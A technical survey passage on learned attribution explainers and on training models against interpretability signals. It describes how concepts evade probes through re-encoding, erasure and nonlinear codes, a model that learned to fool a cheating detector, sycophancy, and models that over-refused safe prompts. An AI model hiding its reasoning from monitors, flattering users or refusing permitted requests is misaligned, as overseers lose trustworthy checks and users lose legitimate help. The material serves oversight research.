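Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, explain why EVAL-X can miss this. Let $v$ be a set of features, $a$ their values, and $E_v = 1$ the event that the explainer selects exactly that set. An explanation is encoding if, for some selections that actually occur,

$$q(y \mid x_v = a,\; E_v = 1) \;\neq\; q(y \mid x_v = a)$$

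In words, knowing that the explainer chose these features says more about the label than the features' values do.

Suppose half of the résumé screener's applicants are men, half have experience and half have a degree, all independently. The decision follows experience for men and education for women, with exceptions in 10% of cases. An applicant with experience has a 90% chance of approval if male and 50% if female, or 70% overall. But the selector shows experience alone only when the applicant is a man, so the chance given that selection is 90%. The gap between 70% and 90% is the encoding. Selecting gender as well would close it, because the selected values would then contain everything that the choice of features reveals.

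Puli and colleagues analyze artificial data with this structure and compare several ways of scoring explanations. ROAR removes the selected features, retrains a predictor on the rest, and favors explanations that leave little to predict from. EVAL-X can be scored by accuracy or, as they do, by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual label, where 0 is perfect and −0.69 is a coin flip. Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from that average:

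$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha \cdot I(E_v;\, y \mid x_v = a)$$

The last term, averaged over explanations, measures how much information about the label comes from the selection itself. With their setting of $\alpha = 20$ and perfectly trained predictors, the screener example gives these results:

| What the explainer shows | Accuracy from remaining fields (ROAR, lower is better) | EVAL-X accuracy | EVAL-X log score | STRIPE-X |
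|---|---|---|---|---|
| The relevant field and gender | 50% | 90% | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| The relevant field only (encoding) | 50% | 90% | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Experience, for everyone | 70% | 70% | −0.61 | −0.61 |

ROAR gives the encoding explanation a perfect score, because a man's education and gender don't help predict his result once his experience is removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that ROAR can favor attributions that contain less information about the model. EVAL-X accuracy also fails here, because EVAL-X still predicts a man's result correctly 90% of the time when given only his experience, though with less confidence than it should have. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, found a similar weakness in practice. Words they chose using only the predicted label still did well on EVAL-X's accuracy measures.

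The log score does better. Puli and colleagues prove that no encoding explanation can reach the highest possible EVAL-X score, but one can still beat a non-encoding explanation that scores below the maximum. If the overseer wants a single field per applicant, the encoding selection scores −0.44 and the non-encoding one scores lower, at −0.61. REAL-X has the same problem because it trains on nearly the same score. In a test with images of cats and dogs, the color of one half of the image determined which of two animal photos set the label. When REAL-X could select only one of the four patches, it always chose the photo that set the label and left out the color.

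STRIPE-X penalizes the encoding explanation heavily enough to rank it last. Puli and colleagues suggest treating an explanation as encoding if it scores below −0.69 on a balanced two-class problem, since a non-encoding one can't do worse than a coin flip. But their proof shows only that, for any given encoding explanation and any given non-encoding one, some large enough penalty weight $\alpha$ ranks the encoding one lower. A fixed $\alpha$ of 20 could therefore miss weak encoding. The penalty also has to be estimated by another trained classifier, and a large $\alpha$ multiplies that classifier's errors.

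Encoding can also occur without joint training. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short reviews that used one adjective for the writer's day and another for a movie. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the adjectives. The researchers asked the model for the movie's sentiment and all the words it based its answer on. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the correct adjective but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied. The explanations had a STRIPE-X score of −2.78, far below the threshold. An overseer who asks a language model to highlight its own evidence may therefore get the same kind of omission as with L2X.

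### Rationales for text classifiers

Researchers have used the same design for text since 2016. A generator selects part of a document, called the rationale, and a predictor classifies the document from the rationale alone. Because the generator reads the whole document, encoding can let unselected words influence the decision even though the predictor never sees them. This undermines the design's appeal, which is that the decision seems to depend only on the selected words.

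*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example in which the generator selected only a period from a beer review that was positive about the beer's appearance. If the generator tends to select periods in positive reviews and other text in negative ones, the predictor learns to associate periods with praise, which rewards the generator for selecting them even more consistently.

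As further evidence, Liu and colleagues trained a generator to select a tenth of each review without regard to prediction accuracy. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, while a predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% on the same fragments. The researchers conclude that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns. It probably had, but the experiment doesn't show that the two networks developed a code. The generator had no reason to develop one, and the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it had probably memorized the training fragments. The 58% may also be a low estimate of how much the fragments reveal, because the second predictor was trained only on full reviews.

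Their remedy, A2I, adds a third network that attacks the predictor. The attacker selects text that makes the predictor give the wrong label, such as a period in a negative review. The predictor is then trained to be undecided about whatever the attacker selects. This training reduced the attacks' success rate from very high to around 50%.

In all nine tests on beer reviews, A2I increased the overlap between the rationales and the passages people had marked as relevant, by 0.9 to 9.0 points on a 100-point scale. On hotel reviews about service, the overlap rose from 33.5 to 47.1 while accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0%, so accuracy alone would not have shown a developer that the rationales had improved. These text results come from a single random seed, so the smaller gains may be noise.

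### Explainers with a fixed target

FastSHAP mostly avoids encoding because no other network learns to decode its scores. Training compares the scores with the values of random subsets, and neither the subsets nor the value function adapts to the explainer, so encoding would only increase the loss. The same is true of CXPlain, AT2 and explainers trained on precomputed Shapley values.

But encoding can return if someone shortens the scores to a list of top features. In the screener example, a man with experience but no degree has a 90% chance of approval, compared with an average of 50%. His exact Shapley values are 0.3 for experience, 0.2 for gender and −0.1 for education, so the full list shows that gender mattered. But a dashboard that shows only the top-scoring field for each decision would show experience for every man and education for every woman. This is the same encoding selection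 as in the table, even though the attributions are exact.

FastSHAP has a related problem called label leakage. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, point out that many methods, including FastSHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, score features separately for each class. If the user asks for the scores of the correct class, features that count against it end up at the bottom of the ranking. The top features can then predict the correct class better than the whole input. In their example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to the hospital, but the chance appears to be 80% when the explanation omits "denies" from "denies chest pain". In tests with heart recordings, retinal images and discharge summaries, the top features from many of these methods did predict the correct class better than the full input.

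An overseer rarely knows the correct answer, so will usually ask about the predicted class. Jethani and colleagues prove that this prevents leakage on average, although the explanation can still make an individual prediction look more certain than it is. Someone deciding whether to overrule a model needs to see the evidence against its answer. Showing negative scores as well as positive ones is a simple way to provide it.

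Their own solution, FastSHAP-KL, changes the value function so that a subset is valuable if it reproduces the model's probabilities for all classes:

$$v(S) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\big\|\,p(y \mid x_S)\big)$$

Each method was evaluated by the average log-likelihood of the correct label as more of its top features are revealed. Compared with standard FastSHAP explaining the predicted class, FastSHAP-KL did much better on retinal images (−1.40 against −1.85), slightly better on heart recordings (−0.075 against −0.088) and slightly worse on discharge summaries (−0.634 against −0.627). FastSHAP-KL's attribution scores show how much a feature contributes to the overall prediction but not which outcome it makes more likely. An overseer who wants to know whether gender helped or hurt an applicant still needs the class-specific scores.

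### Models that add up their own attributions

Some researchers build the explainer into the model, so that the feature scores sum to the prediction. As with FastSHAP's normalization, a correct total doesn't make the individual scores correct, so something else has to tie each score to its feature.

*Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) does this through the architecture. Its model consists of small modules that each see only a few features, usually two to four. Each module calculates exact Shapley values by running its own small network on every subset of its features, with the features outside the subset held at a fixed baseline. The model adds up the modules' outputs. Because Shapley values are additive, summing the modules' values gives exact Shapley values for the whole model, even if it has learned its task badly.

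However, the model can't represent an interaction among more features than a single module takes as input. It also needs many modules, since covering every pair of 196 image regions would take 19,110. Wang and colleagues developed a deep version that stacks several layers and can represent more complex patterns. Its scores still sum to the prediction, and a feature at its baseline value still gets a score of zero, but the scores are no longer guaranteed to be Shapley values.

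ViaSHAP works with ordinary architectures. Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, train one network to output a score $\phi_i(x)$ for each feature, and define the prediction $F(x)$ as the sum of the scores. They add a version of FastSHAP's loss to the usual prediction loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{prediction loss} + \beta\;\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\Big(F(x_S) - F(x_\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x)\Big)^2\Big]$$

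The network is therefore both the explainer and the explained model. Alkhatib and colleagues prove that the scores are exact Shapley values if training minimizes the second term perfectly. Their proof assumes this term falls to zero, which can happen only if the features don't interact. In the earlier spam filter example, even the exact scores left a loss of 0.01. The result probably also holds for models with interactions, because a flexible network can redistribute the scores without changing their sum. But training can also reduce the loss by making the features interact less, so it may simplify the model to make it easier to explain.

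On 25 tabular datasets, joint training did little harm to predictions. The best version of ViaSHAP had the highest average rank, though its lead over XGBoost, a popular decision-tree method, was not statistically significant. It also did better than the same network trained without the Shapley term. This version uses Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. Versions with standard networks did worse than every other method tested.

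The attributions were less consistent. Alkhatib and colleagues compared them with KernelSHAP's estimates, running KernelSHAP until those estimates stopped changing, and found the attributions more accurate than FastSHAP's scores for the same models. Their cosine similarity with KernelSHAP (1 means the same direction) was about 0.97 on several datasets, but 0.53 on PC2 and 0.47 on MC1. Predictions on both of those datasets were better than XGBoost's, so good predictions don't imply good attributions.

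Built-in scores can't go out of date as FastSHAP's can, because any change to the prediction changes at least one score, but the new scores may still be wrong. If a developer fine-tunes a ViaSHAP model with only the prediction loss, the scores will still add up to the prediction, but nothing will keep them close to the Shapley values. The single-layer networks of Wang and colleagues avoid this problem because their scores are exact for any weights.

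## What happens when a model is trained on its own attributions?

ViaSHAP trains a network on its own attributions to make them accurate. An overseer may have a more ambitious goal, which is to change what a model relies on. The usual tool is an attribution penalty, a term in the training loss that grows when an unwanted feature gets a high score. For a résumé screener with parameters $\theta$, the loss might be

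$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \text{task loss} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[g_{\text{gender}}(x)^2\big]$$

where $g_{\text{gender}}(x)$ is the explainer's score for gender and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

If $g$ is a frozen input-only explainer, this penalty does nothing. The score depends only on the résumé and the explainer's parameters, so its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is zero.

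Efficiency normalization would create a gradient, but that gradient would not target the model's reliance on a feature. Suppose the explainer gives gender a score of −0.2 on a résumé with ten fields, and the developer uses the model being trained to compute the total that the scores must sum to. Normalization then adds a tenth of any change in the model's output to every field's score. Training could therefore move gender's score toward zero by raising the prediction for that applicant, without reducing the model's reliance on gender.

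An activation-reading explainer does pass a useful gradient back, because $\theta$ determines the activations $a$ that it reads:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial g}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}$$

Refitting an input-only explainer during training updates its scores but doesn't by itself give the model a gradient, because each new version is still a fixed function of the input. The developer has to let the gradient flow through the fitting, which FastSHAP's loss allows if the subset values $v(S)$ come from the model itself instead of a surrogate. Training the model on that loss with gender's score held at zero would penalize any change in output when gender is hidden.

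Reinforcement learning offers another route, because the model samples an answer $y$ and training makes well-rewarded answers more likely. The developer can subtract an attribution score from the reward. The gradient of the average score has two parts, which Fel and colleagues write out for concept detectors:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[g] = \mathbb{E}\big[g\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, g\big]$$

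Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The first part changes which answers the model gives, and the second changes the score of a given answer. For a frozen input-only explainer, the second part is zero. The first part can still have an effect, but only if the explainer's score depends on the answer as well as the prompt, since a score that is the same for every answer favors none of them. Even then, the model may learn to give different answers instead of the same answers for better reasons.

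### Spreading a reward over an answer

Some methods use attributions in reinforcement learning but do not compute them for the model being trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model gives each finished answer one score, having been trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) explains that the language model receives this score only at the end of the answer, which makes it hard to work out which words contributed to it.

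*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives each token a share of the reward based on the attention weights in the reward model's last layer, averaged over its heads. *SCAR* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide the reward among segments of text, and points out that attention weights can't be negative. If a helpful sentence adds 0.9 to an answer's reward and an insult subtracts 0.3, the total is 0.6. Shapley values can assign 0.9 and −0.3, while attention weights might assign 0.4 and 0.2 and so reward the insult.

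*SCAR* reports that, on three language tasks, training was faster and final rewards were higher than when using a single score or attention-based shares. Higher rewards show that the method optimizes the reward model's score more effectively, which doesn't necessarily mean the answers are better.

These attributions describe what the reward model responded to, so they are little help to an overseer who wants to know what the language model relies on. They are also less circular. The reward model stays fixed, so a learned explainer for it would not go out of date, although the language model might start writing text unlike the explainer's training data. With efficiency normalization, the explainer's errors could shift credit between sentences and reinforce the wrong ones, but they would not change an answer's total reward.

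### Penalizing the wrong reasons

In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez trained classifiers with a penalty on their own gradients. A person marks the features that should not matter, with $M_{nd} = 1$ if feature $d$ is irrelevant to example $n$ and 0 otherwise. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) writes the penalty as

$$L_{\text{exp}} = \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(M_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2$$

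where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The strength $\lambda$ should make this penalty about as large as the ordinary loss. Ross and colleagues found that models trained this way could learn rules that generalize, even when the training data did not settle which rule was right.

A follow-up, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), argues that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behavior, constraining the explanations should also change the behavior. The argument depends on that faithfulness, but a model can also satisfy the penalty by making its explanations less faithful.

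The penalty's effect also depends on its exact formula. Fel and colleagues show that a penalty on the gradient of the loss vanishes when a model fits its training data perfectly, even if the fit relies only on the unwanted concept. They include the 2017 penalty in this criticism, but it mostly doesn't apply to the formula above, which sums the log probabilities of all the classes. For a linear model with two classes, a weight $w$ and a predicted probability $p$, the gradient is $(1 - 2p)\,w$, which stays large when the model is confident and vanishes only when it is undecided.

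### Birds and backgrounds

Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, penalize reliance on concepts inside the model instead of on individual inputs. They split the model at a chosen layer. The part below, the encoder, turns an input into a list of activations $z$, and the part above, the readout, turns the activations into a score $s(z)$. A concept such as a water background corresponds to a direction $v$ in the activations. The simplest attribution is the slope of the score in that direction, and the penalty is its average square:

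$$\nu = \langle \nabla s(z),\, v\rangle, \qquad \text{penalty} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\nu^2]$$

They computed these attributions from the current model at each training step, without a learned explainer. The attribution is already a gradient, so training on it takes a second backward pass.

Their main test used Waterbirds, where a model classifies birds as landbirds or waterbirds. In the 2,066 training images, every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. The test images showed each bird on both backgrounds. To find the background direction, the researchers placed each of 64 birds on both backgrounds and subtracted the average activations for land from those for water (the difference of means).

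The measure of success is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. The image model DINOv2 reached 51.6% with ordinary training. A penalty at the last layer raised this to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the form of attribution. A penalty at an intermediate layer raised it to between 85.9% and 93.8%.

This is a large improvement, but the penalty relied on information that ordinary training lacked. Someone had to know that the background was a problem and supply images of the same bird on both backgrounds. Fel and colleagues tried to remove that requirement for chest X-rays of collapsed lungs. In their training data, every patient with a collapsed lung also had a chest drain, so a classifier could detect the treatment instead of the disease. Without mentioning drains, they asked a language model to inspect 120 features inside the classifier's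 encoder and pick out those that looked like shortcuts. It selected 38, including some for tubes, electrodes and text printed on the image.

Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.3% on the X-rays, and training on balanced data reached 56.0%. In several cases, penalties based on the language model's choices did at least as well as training on balanced data. But each group had only 25 test patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points and small differences are unreliable. The result is still promising for an overseer who doesn't know in advance what to look for.

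### Two coordinates

A penalty can reduce an attribution to zero while the model keeps using the same information. Suppose a résumé screener learns from past hiring scores that added a bonus for men. The scores were $q + g$, where $q$ is an applicant's qualifications and $g$ is gender, coded as +1 for men and −1 for women. The model stores two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and its readout combines them. A developer penalizes the gradient attribution to $z_1$.

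| Stage | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Model's score | Attribution to $z_1$ | Change in score if gender changes from female to male |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | $g$ | $q$ | $z_1 + z_2$ | 1 | 2 |
| The readout stops using $z_1$ | $g$ | $q$ | $z_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| The encoder adds gender to $z_2$ | $g$ | $q + g$ | $z_2$ | 0 | 2 |

In the last row, the penalty is zero, and the model discriminates exactly as much as at the start. A probe that reads $z_1$ would still detect gender, but the attribution wrongly suggests that the model ignores $z_1$.

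Gender returns because it helps the model match the biased scores. Let $c$ be the amount of gender information in $z_2$, so that $z_2 = q + cg$. If $q$ and $g$ are independent, the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1, each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap:

$$c \leftarrow c + 0.1\,(1 - c)$$

Starting from zero, $c$ reaches 0.65 after 10 steps and 0.90 after 22. Fel and colleagues prove a more general version for two-layer linear models in which a developer blocks the original direction completely. The new encoding grows in the direction the readout already uses, at a rate proportional to the correlation between the model's errors and the unwanted concept. If the model can fit the data without the concept, this correlation disappears and the encoding stops growing. That probably helped with the birds, since the bird alone is enough to predict every training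 label. The biased hiring scores would be a harder test.

Recomputing the direction helps. In the last row of the table, changing gender moves both coordinates equally, so the new difference of means is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and the attribution along it is 0.71, not zero. The readout can satisfy the new penalty with weights of −1 and 1, which give a score of $-g + (q + g) = q$. The old penalty would have prevented this solution because it applies to any use of $z_1$, even to subtract the bonus.

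### How a concept escapes its detector

After training, a developer may want to know whether the concept is still detectable. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels of monitoring, each allowing more changes to the original detector than the last.

| Level | Monitor |
|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe, unchanged |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer |
| 3 | A nonlinear probe at the same layer |
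| 4 | A probe at a different layer |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the inputs or outputs |

These levels test only whether a monitor can detect the concept, so they don't show whether the model relies on it. For example, gender might remain easy to detect at level 1 in an ideal résumé screener that never uses it.

Fel and colleagues found three reasons why the original probe can fail. One is re-encoding, as in the example with two coordinates. When they kept the penalized background direction fixed, worst-group accuracy improved, but the model encoded the background in a new direction that the penalty didn't cover, where a new linear probe can find it.

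Another is erasure, where the encoder stops representing the background. Whether this happens depends on the form of the attribution. The plain gradient measures how strongly the readout uses the direction $v$. Gradient times input multiplies this by the amount of the concept in the activations, $\langle z, v\rangle$, so the encoder can bring the penalty to zero by removing the concept. At the last layer, penalizing the plain gradient left the original probe working almost perfectly, while the most accurate penalties brought it down toward chance.

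For fixed activations and a linear readout, all these attributions lead to the same solution, so their results differ only when the encoder can change. A developer can prevent erasure by treating $\langle z, v\rangle$ as a constant when computing the penalty's gradient. As Fel and colleagues gradually let more of that gradient through, the background switched abruptly from readable to unreadable. Erasure stops the readout from using the background, but it also leaves an overseer with one less way to check. Erasure would be the wrong choice for a concept such as harmfulness, which a model needs to recognize to refuse a request.

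The last way a concept can go undetected is nonlinear encoding, which linear probes can't decode. Suppose a model stores the product of background and bird size, each coded as +1 or −1, and both sizes are equally common on each background. The product averages zero for both land and water, so a linear probe on it can't predict the background. A later layer that also receives the bird's size can recover the background by multiplying the product by the size.

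Fel and colleagues saw something similar when they applied LEACE at an intermediate layer. LEACE is an older method that equalizes the average activations of the two backgrounds. The original probe's AUC fell to 0.44 and a new linear probe's to 0.59, while a nonlinear probe still reached 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again. None of the attribution penalties in the same experiment lowered the original probe's AUC below 0.98.

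#### How often to refresh

Refreshing the direction counters re-encoding only if the refreshes come faster than the model can rebuild the concept. On the bird images, with a refresh every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first refresh and stayed there. With a refresh every 5,000 steps, the model's reliance on the background grew back between refreshes.

Refreshing very often has its own risk. In a small artificial network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly found the unwanted feature's current direction and removed it completely.

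| Steps between refreshes | How much of the feature a linear probe explains | Accuracy after one more removal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | 90% to 93% | About 50% |
| 10 or fewer | At most 1.4% | 80% |

The best possible accuracy was 80.6% with the unwanted feature and 65.2% without it. When refreshes were frequent, the network therefore still used the feature almost fully, through a nonlinear code, and a nonlinear probe explained 99% of the feature. When refreshes were slow, the network rebuilt the feature in the same directions as useful information, so the next removal damaged both. These results come from a single random seed and from complete removal, which is harsher than a moderate penalty. They still suggest that a developer who refreshes often should also check for the feature with a nonlinear probe.

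### Sycophancy in language models

The same method also worked on a problem that is hard to find in the training data. Fel and colleagues trained the open language model OLMo 3 7B with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one of two replies. In about 125,000 pairs, a large model had written the preferred reply and a small model the other. The training made OLMo more sycophantic, meaning that it more often changed its answer to a factual question when a user objected. A language model used as a judge labeled fewer than 1% of the examples sycophantic, and more of those were rejected replies than preferred ones.

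The researchers found the direction by comparing the model's activations in conversations where it gave in with those where it kept a correct answer. They then penalized the model when its preference margin, which measures how strongly it favors one reply, depended on that direction. When the penalty used gradient times input, sycophancy stayed close to its level before this stage of training, and the model kept nearly all the gains on six benchmarks. Filtering the data and adjusting the rewards did little better than training more gently. Gradient times input also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, with similar penalty strengths.

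The original sycophancy probe's AUC fell slightly, from 0.981 to 0.931, but a new linear probe was still perfect. This run refreshed the direction every 10 steps, so frequent refreshes don't always produce a nonlinear code.

Other forms of attribution, such as adding noise or swapping in another example's concept value, did not help with sycophancy, although they had worked well on the birds. Developers can't yet predict which form will work. The sycophancy measure counts every changed answer, so it doesn't show whether the model still accepts a user's correction when the user is right.

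### What a learned explainer would add

Fel and colleagues computed the attributions directly, so their results apply to a signal that is always up to date. A learned explainer would add its own errors and delays.

Write $\phi$ for the true attribution and $e$ for the explainer's error. The penalty is then

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi + e)^2\big]$$

Training can lower this by bringing $\phi$ to zero, which is the goal, or by producing activations where $e$ cancels $\phi$. In the earlier AT2 example, an attention head with a coefficient of 2 added 0.6 to the score of an applicant's pronoun. If training moves that attention to a head with a coefficient of 0.1, it adds only 0.03 to the score, even if the second head carries the same information to the same later layers.

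Even an accurate explainer can push training in the wrong direction, because the penalty's gradient depends on the slope of the explainer's score. For example, an error of $0.01\sin(100a)$ never exceeds 0.01, but its slope can be as large as 1. Accuracy tests like those for FastSHAP and AT2 don't measure slope error, and ordinary explainer training doesn't control it.

The closest evidence comes from a test in which Fel and colleagues penalized the wrong direction. With a frozen encoder, penalizing the difference of means gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90% on the birds, while penalizing the direction of a logistic probe trained to detect the background from the same images gave about 80%. Good detection doesn't guarantee a good training signal, because the direction that best separates the two backgrounds may not be the one in which the activations move when the background changes.

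Delay would be a problem because a learned explainer takes longer to refresh than a direction. Sycophancy training took 975 steps with a refresh every 10 steps, or about 97 refreshes. Training VSTREAM takes about 4.5 GPU hours for a model of similar size, so retraining it from scratch that often would take around 440 GPU hours, though starting each time from the previous coefficients would take less. But in the example with two coordinates, the model had already rebuilt 65% of its reliance on gender after 10 steps.

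For a single concept, a learned explainer probably isn't worth using in training. Direct attribution takes one extra backward pass, while the explainer would be less accurate and need constant retraining. The explainer could save compute if the penalty used Shapley values, but a developer would also need Shapley values as labels each time they retrained it.

Using the explainer's scores as a reward avoids passing gradients through the explainer, but training still favors answers that the explainer wrongly scores well. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers rely on improper evidence, and the explainer catches 95 of them. If training removes everything the explainer catches, 5 bad answers remain and the explainer detects none of them. Its detection rate has fallen from 95% to zero, but the developer sees a perfect score.

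### Should developers train on these tools?

Many safety researchers think that developers should not train on interpretability signals. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) that developers should train only on a model's outputs, never on its methods or on the tools that reveal them. Steven Byrnes quotes the central warning, that "you are training the AI to obfuscate its thinking", in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026).

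The best argument for this view is that a detector is valuable as an independent check. If a developer has never trained a model on the detector and it flags nothing, that is evidence that the model is safe. After such training, the same result could mean that the model is safe or that the detector no longer works, and the detector's output can't show which. Losing this check matters most for the most dangerous behavior, such as deception, which is hard to see in outputs.

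Some of the Goodfire experiments support this concern. In one, Fel and colleagues trained a language model on puzzles about combining numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target, while a forbidden file gave the exact number, and the researchers penalized the model when a probe detected cheating. The penalty depended on whether a concept was present, not on its attribution. Every version suppressed cheating, but when the gradient passed through the probe, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%. When the probe's score was used only in the reward, accuracy stayed between 87% and 90%. In a longer experiment on harmful answers, passing the gradient through the probe reduced its AUC to 0.30, so it usually rated harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. In both experiments, a new linear probe could still detect the behavior.

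The counterargument is that training on outputs alone leaves too much to chance. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay, co-founder Tom McGrath gives the example of a text that solves math problems in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on it learns both the math and the voice. Developers usually discover such side effects only after training, but interpretability tools could show them beforehand what each example would teach and let them choose what the model learns. These choices can be very specific. In the Goodfire study, researchers trained a readout for golf ball images to rely on the tee when one was visible and on the ball otherwise. On images with a tee, covering the tee lowered the readout's score by about 27%, while covering the ball lowered it by about 7%.

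McGrath accepts that simple versions fail because the model finds a way around them, and proposes methods that don't work against what the model learns from the data. One method runs the reward probe on a frozen copy of the model. According to the essay, this reduced hallucinations through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

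Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, argues that all training puts pressure on some imperfect measure, and that nobody has shown internal measures to be worse than behavioral ones. Some goals, such as doing something for the right reasons, may also be much easier to specify internally. Nanda suggests that a constraint can hold if getting around it is harder than learning the desired alternative. This is consistent with the difference between the bird images, where the model could fit every label without using the background, and the biased hiring scores, which it could not fit without using gender.

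Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about straightforward training of language models, but sees an exception when the reward doesn't directly change the part of the system that the tool reads, because training then has no gradient that directly undermines the tool. In a later correction, Byrnes notes that if the system happens to deceive in a way the tool misses, the reward will still reinforce that deception.

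A frozen copy has the same limitation. In Fel and colleagues' longest runs on harmful answers, the original probe still worked and measured harm stayed near zero, but the training pressure had shifted from the activations to the text, and the models had learned to fill their answers with moralizing or repeated refusals. They answered only 40% and 58% of safe prompts.

The dispute is hardest to settle for tools that developers keep refitting. Nanda expects refitting to make the training more effective, but worries that it could produce models that are difficult to probe at all, whereas a new probe might still work after training with a frozen one. The Goodfire results are mixed. In the sycophancy run, a new linear probe still worked perfectly despite frequent refitting. On the bird images, which also involved refitting, the most accurate last-layer penalties left the background hard to detect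 even for a new nonlinear probe, and the small artificial network developed a nonlinear code. Fel and colleagues leave open whether their mostly favorable results will hold for the largest models and training runs.

McGrath suggests a compromise in which developers train with one set of tools and test with another. Training tools have to be fast, while a test before release can use far more compute. A learned explainer and its slower reference attribution fit these two roles, but they are not independent, because the explainer learned to reproduce the reference. If both measure reliance by hiding the gender field, a screener that switches to inferring gender from first names could pass both the explainer's check during training and the slower test before release.

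## How can bad attributions be caught cheaply?

An overseer who computes the reference attribution for every output doesn't need a learned explainer. To keep most of the explainer's savings in computation, a check must either use very few runs of the explained model or compute the slow reference attribution for only a small share of outputs.

### Do the scores add up?

Exact Shapley values always have the right total, which *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) calls the efficiency constraint, but a learned explainer's raw scores may not. The efficiency check measures the gap:

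$$r = v(N) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i}\hat\phi_i$$

The check takes at most two evaluations. With a fixed baseline, $v(N)$ is the output the model has already produced and $v(\varnothing)$ is the same for every input, so the check needs almost no extra computation.

A large gap proves that some scores are wrong. The errors in the scores must sum to the gap $r$, so with $d$ features the total squared error is at least $r^2/d$. If ten scores miss their total by 0.3, at least one is off by 0.03 or more. Scores can also be wrong when the gap is zero, because their errors can cancel, as they did in the faulty spam labels of 0.4 and 0.4.

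Efficiency normalization forces the scores to sum to the correct total, so an overseer has to measure the gap between their sum and that total before normalizing. Even then, an overseer can learn little about FastSHAP from the gap, because Jethani and colleagues also normalize during training. Adding the same number to every raw score leaves the normalized scores unchanged, so the training loss doesn't penalize raw scores that have the wrong sum. The check works better for explainers trained on precomputed Shapley values without normalization. It doesn't apply to AT2, whose scores have no fixed total.

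The check's main advantage is that it uses the current model's output. If fine-tuning leads a résumé screener to subtract 0.2 for an applicant's gender, the sum of an old explainer's scores will miss the new output by an extra 0.2. The overseer learns that the explainer is out of date, but not which feature is responsible.

Exact attributions always sum to the required total, whatever evidence the model relies on, so this check can't catch a model that reaches the same outputs from different evidence. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, trained a linear classifier to predict which Telegram messages people would forward most. Its attributions matched the required total to within $2 \times 10^{-15}$. When they cut the training set from 4,000 messages to 300, the sums were still correct, but the classifier relied on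 different evidence, and the distance between its overall attribution profile and a reference profile rose from 0.13 to 0.33.

### Predicting the explainer's mistakes

*Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) estimates how wrong the explainer is likely to be on each input and uses extra compute only where the estimated error is high. In one example, a classifier rated a lukewarm pizza review as negative, and the learned explainer missed the phrase "not amazing", which the reference attribution had highlighted. The method lowered the explanation's mean squared error for this review from 0.31 to 0.07.

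Monteiro Paes and colleagues measure uncertainty in two ways. The first is to train 20 explainers that differ only in their random seed and see how much their scores vary. This takes a lot of compute, because the overseer has to train and run all 20. The second is to train one small network to predict the squared difference between the explainer's scores and a sampled attribution, which they describe as less grounded in theory but much easier to deploy.

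The rest of the method has four steps:

1. Choose the coverage, which is the share of inputs that will keep the explainer's scores, such as 80%.
2. Measure doubt on a separate calibration set, and set the threshold so that 80% of those inputs fall below it.
3. For a new input below the threshold, use the explainer's scores $\hat\phi$ unchanged.
4. For an input above it, compute a sampled attribution $\tilde\phi$ and report the mixture $\lambda\hat\phi + (1-\lambda)\tilde\phi$.

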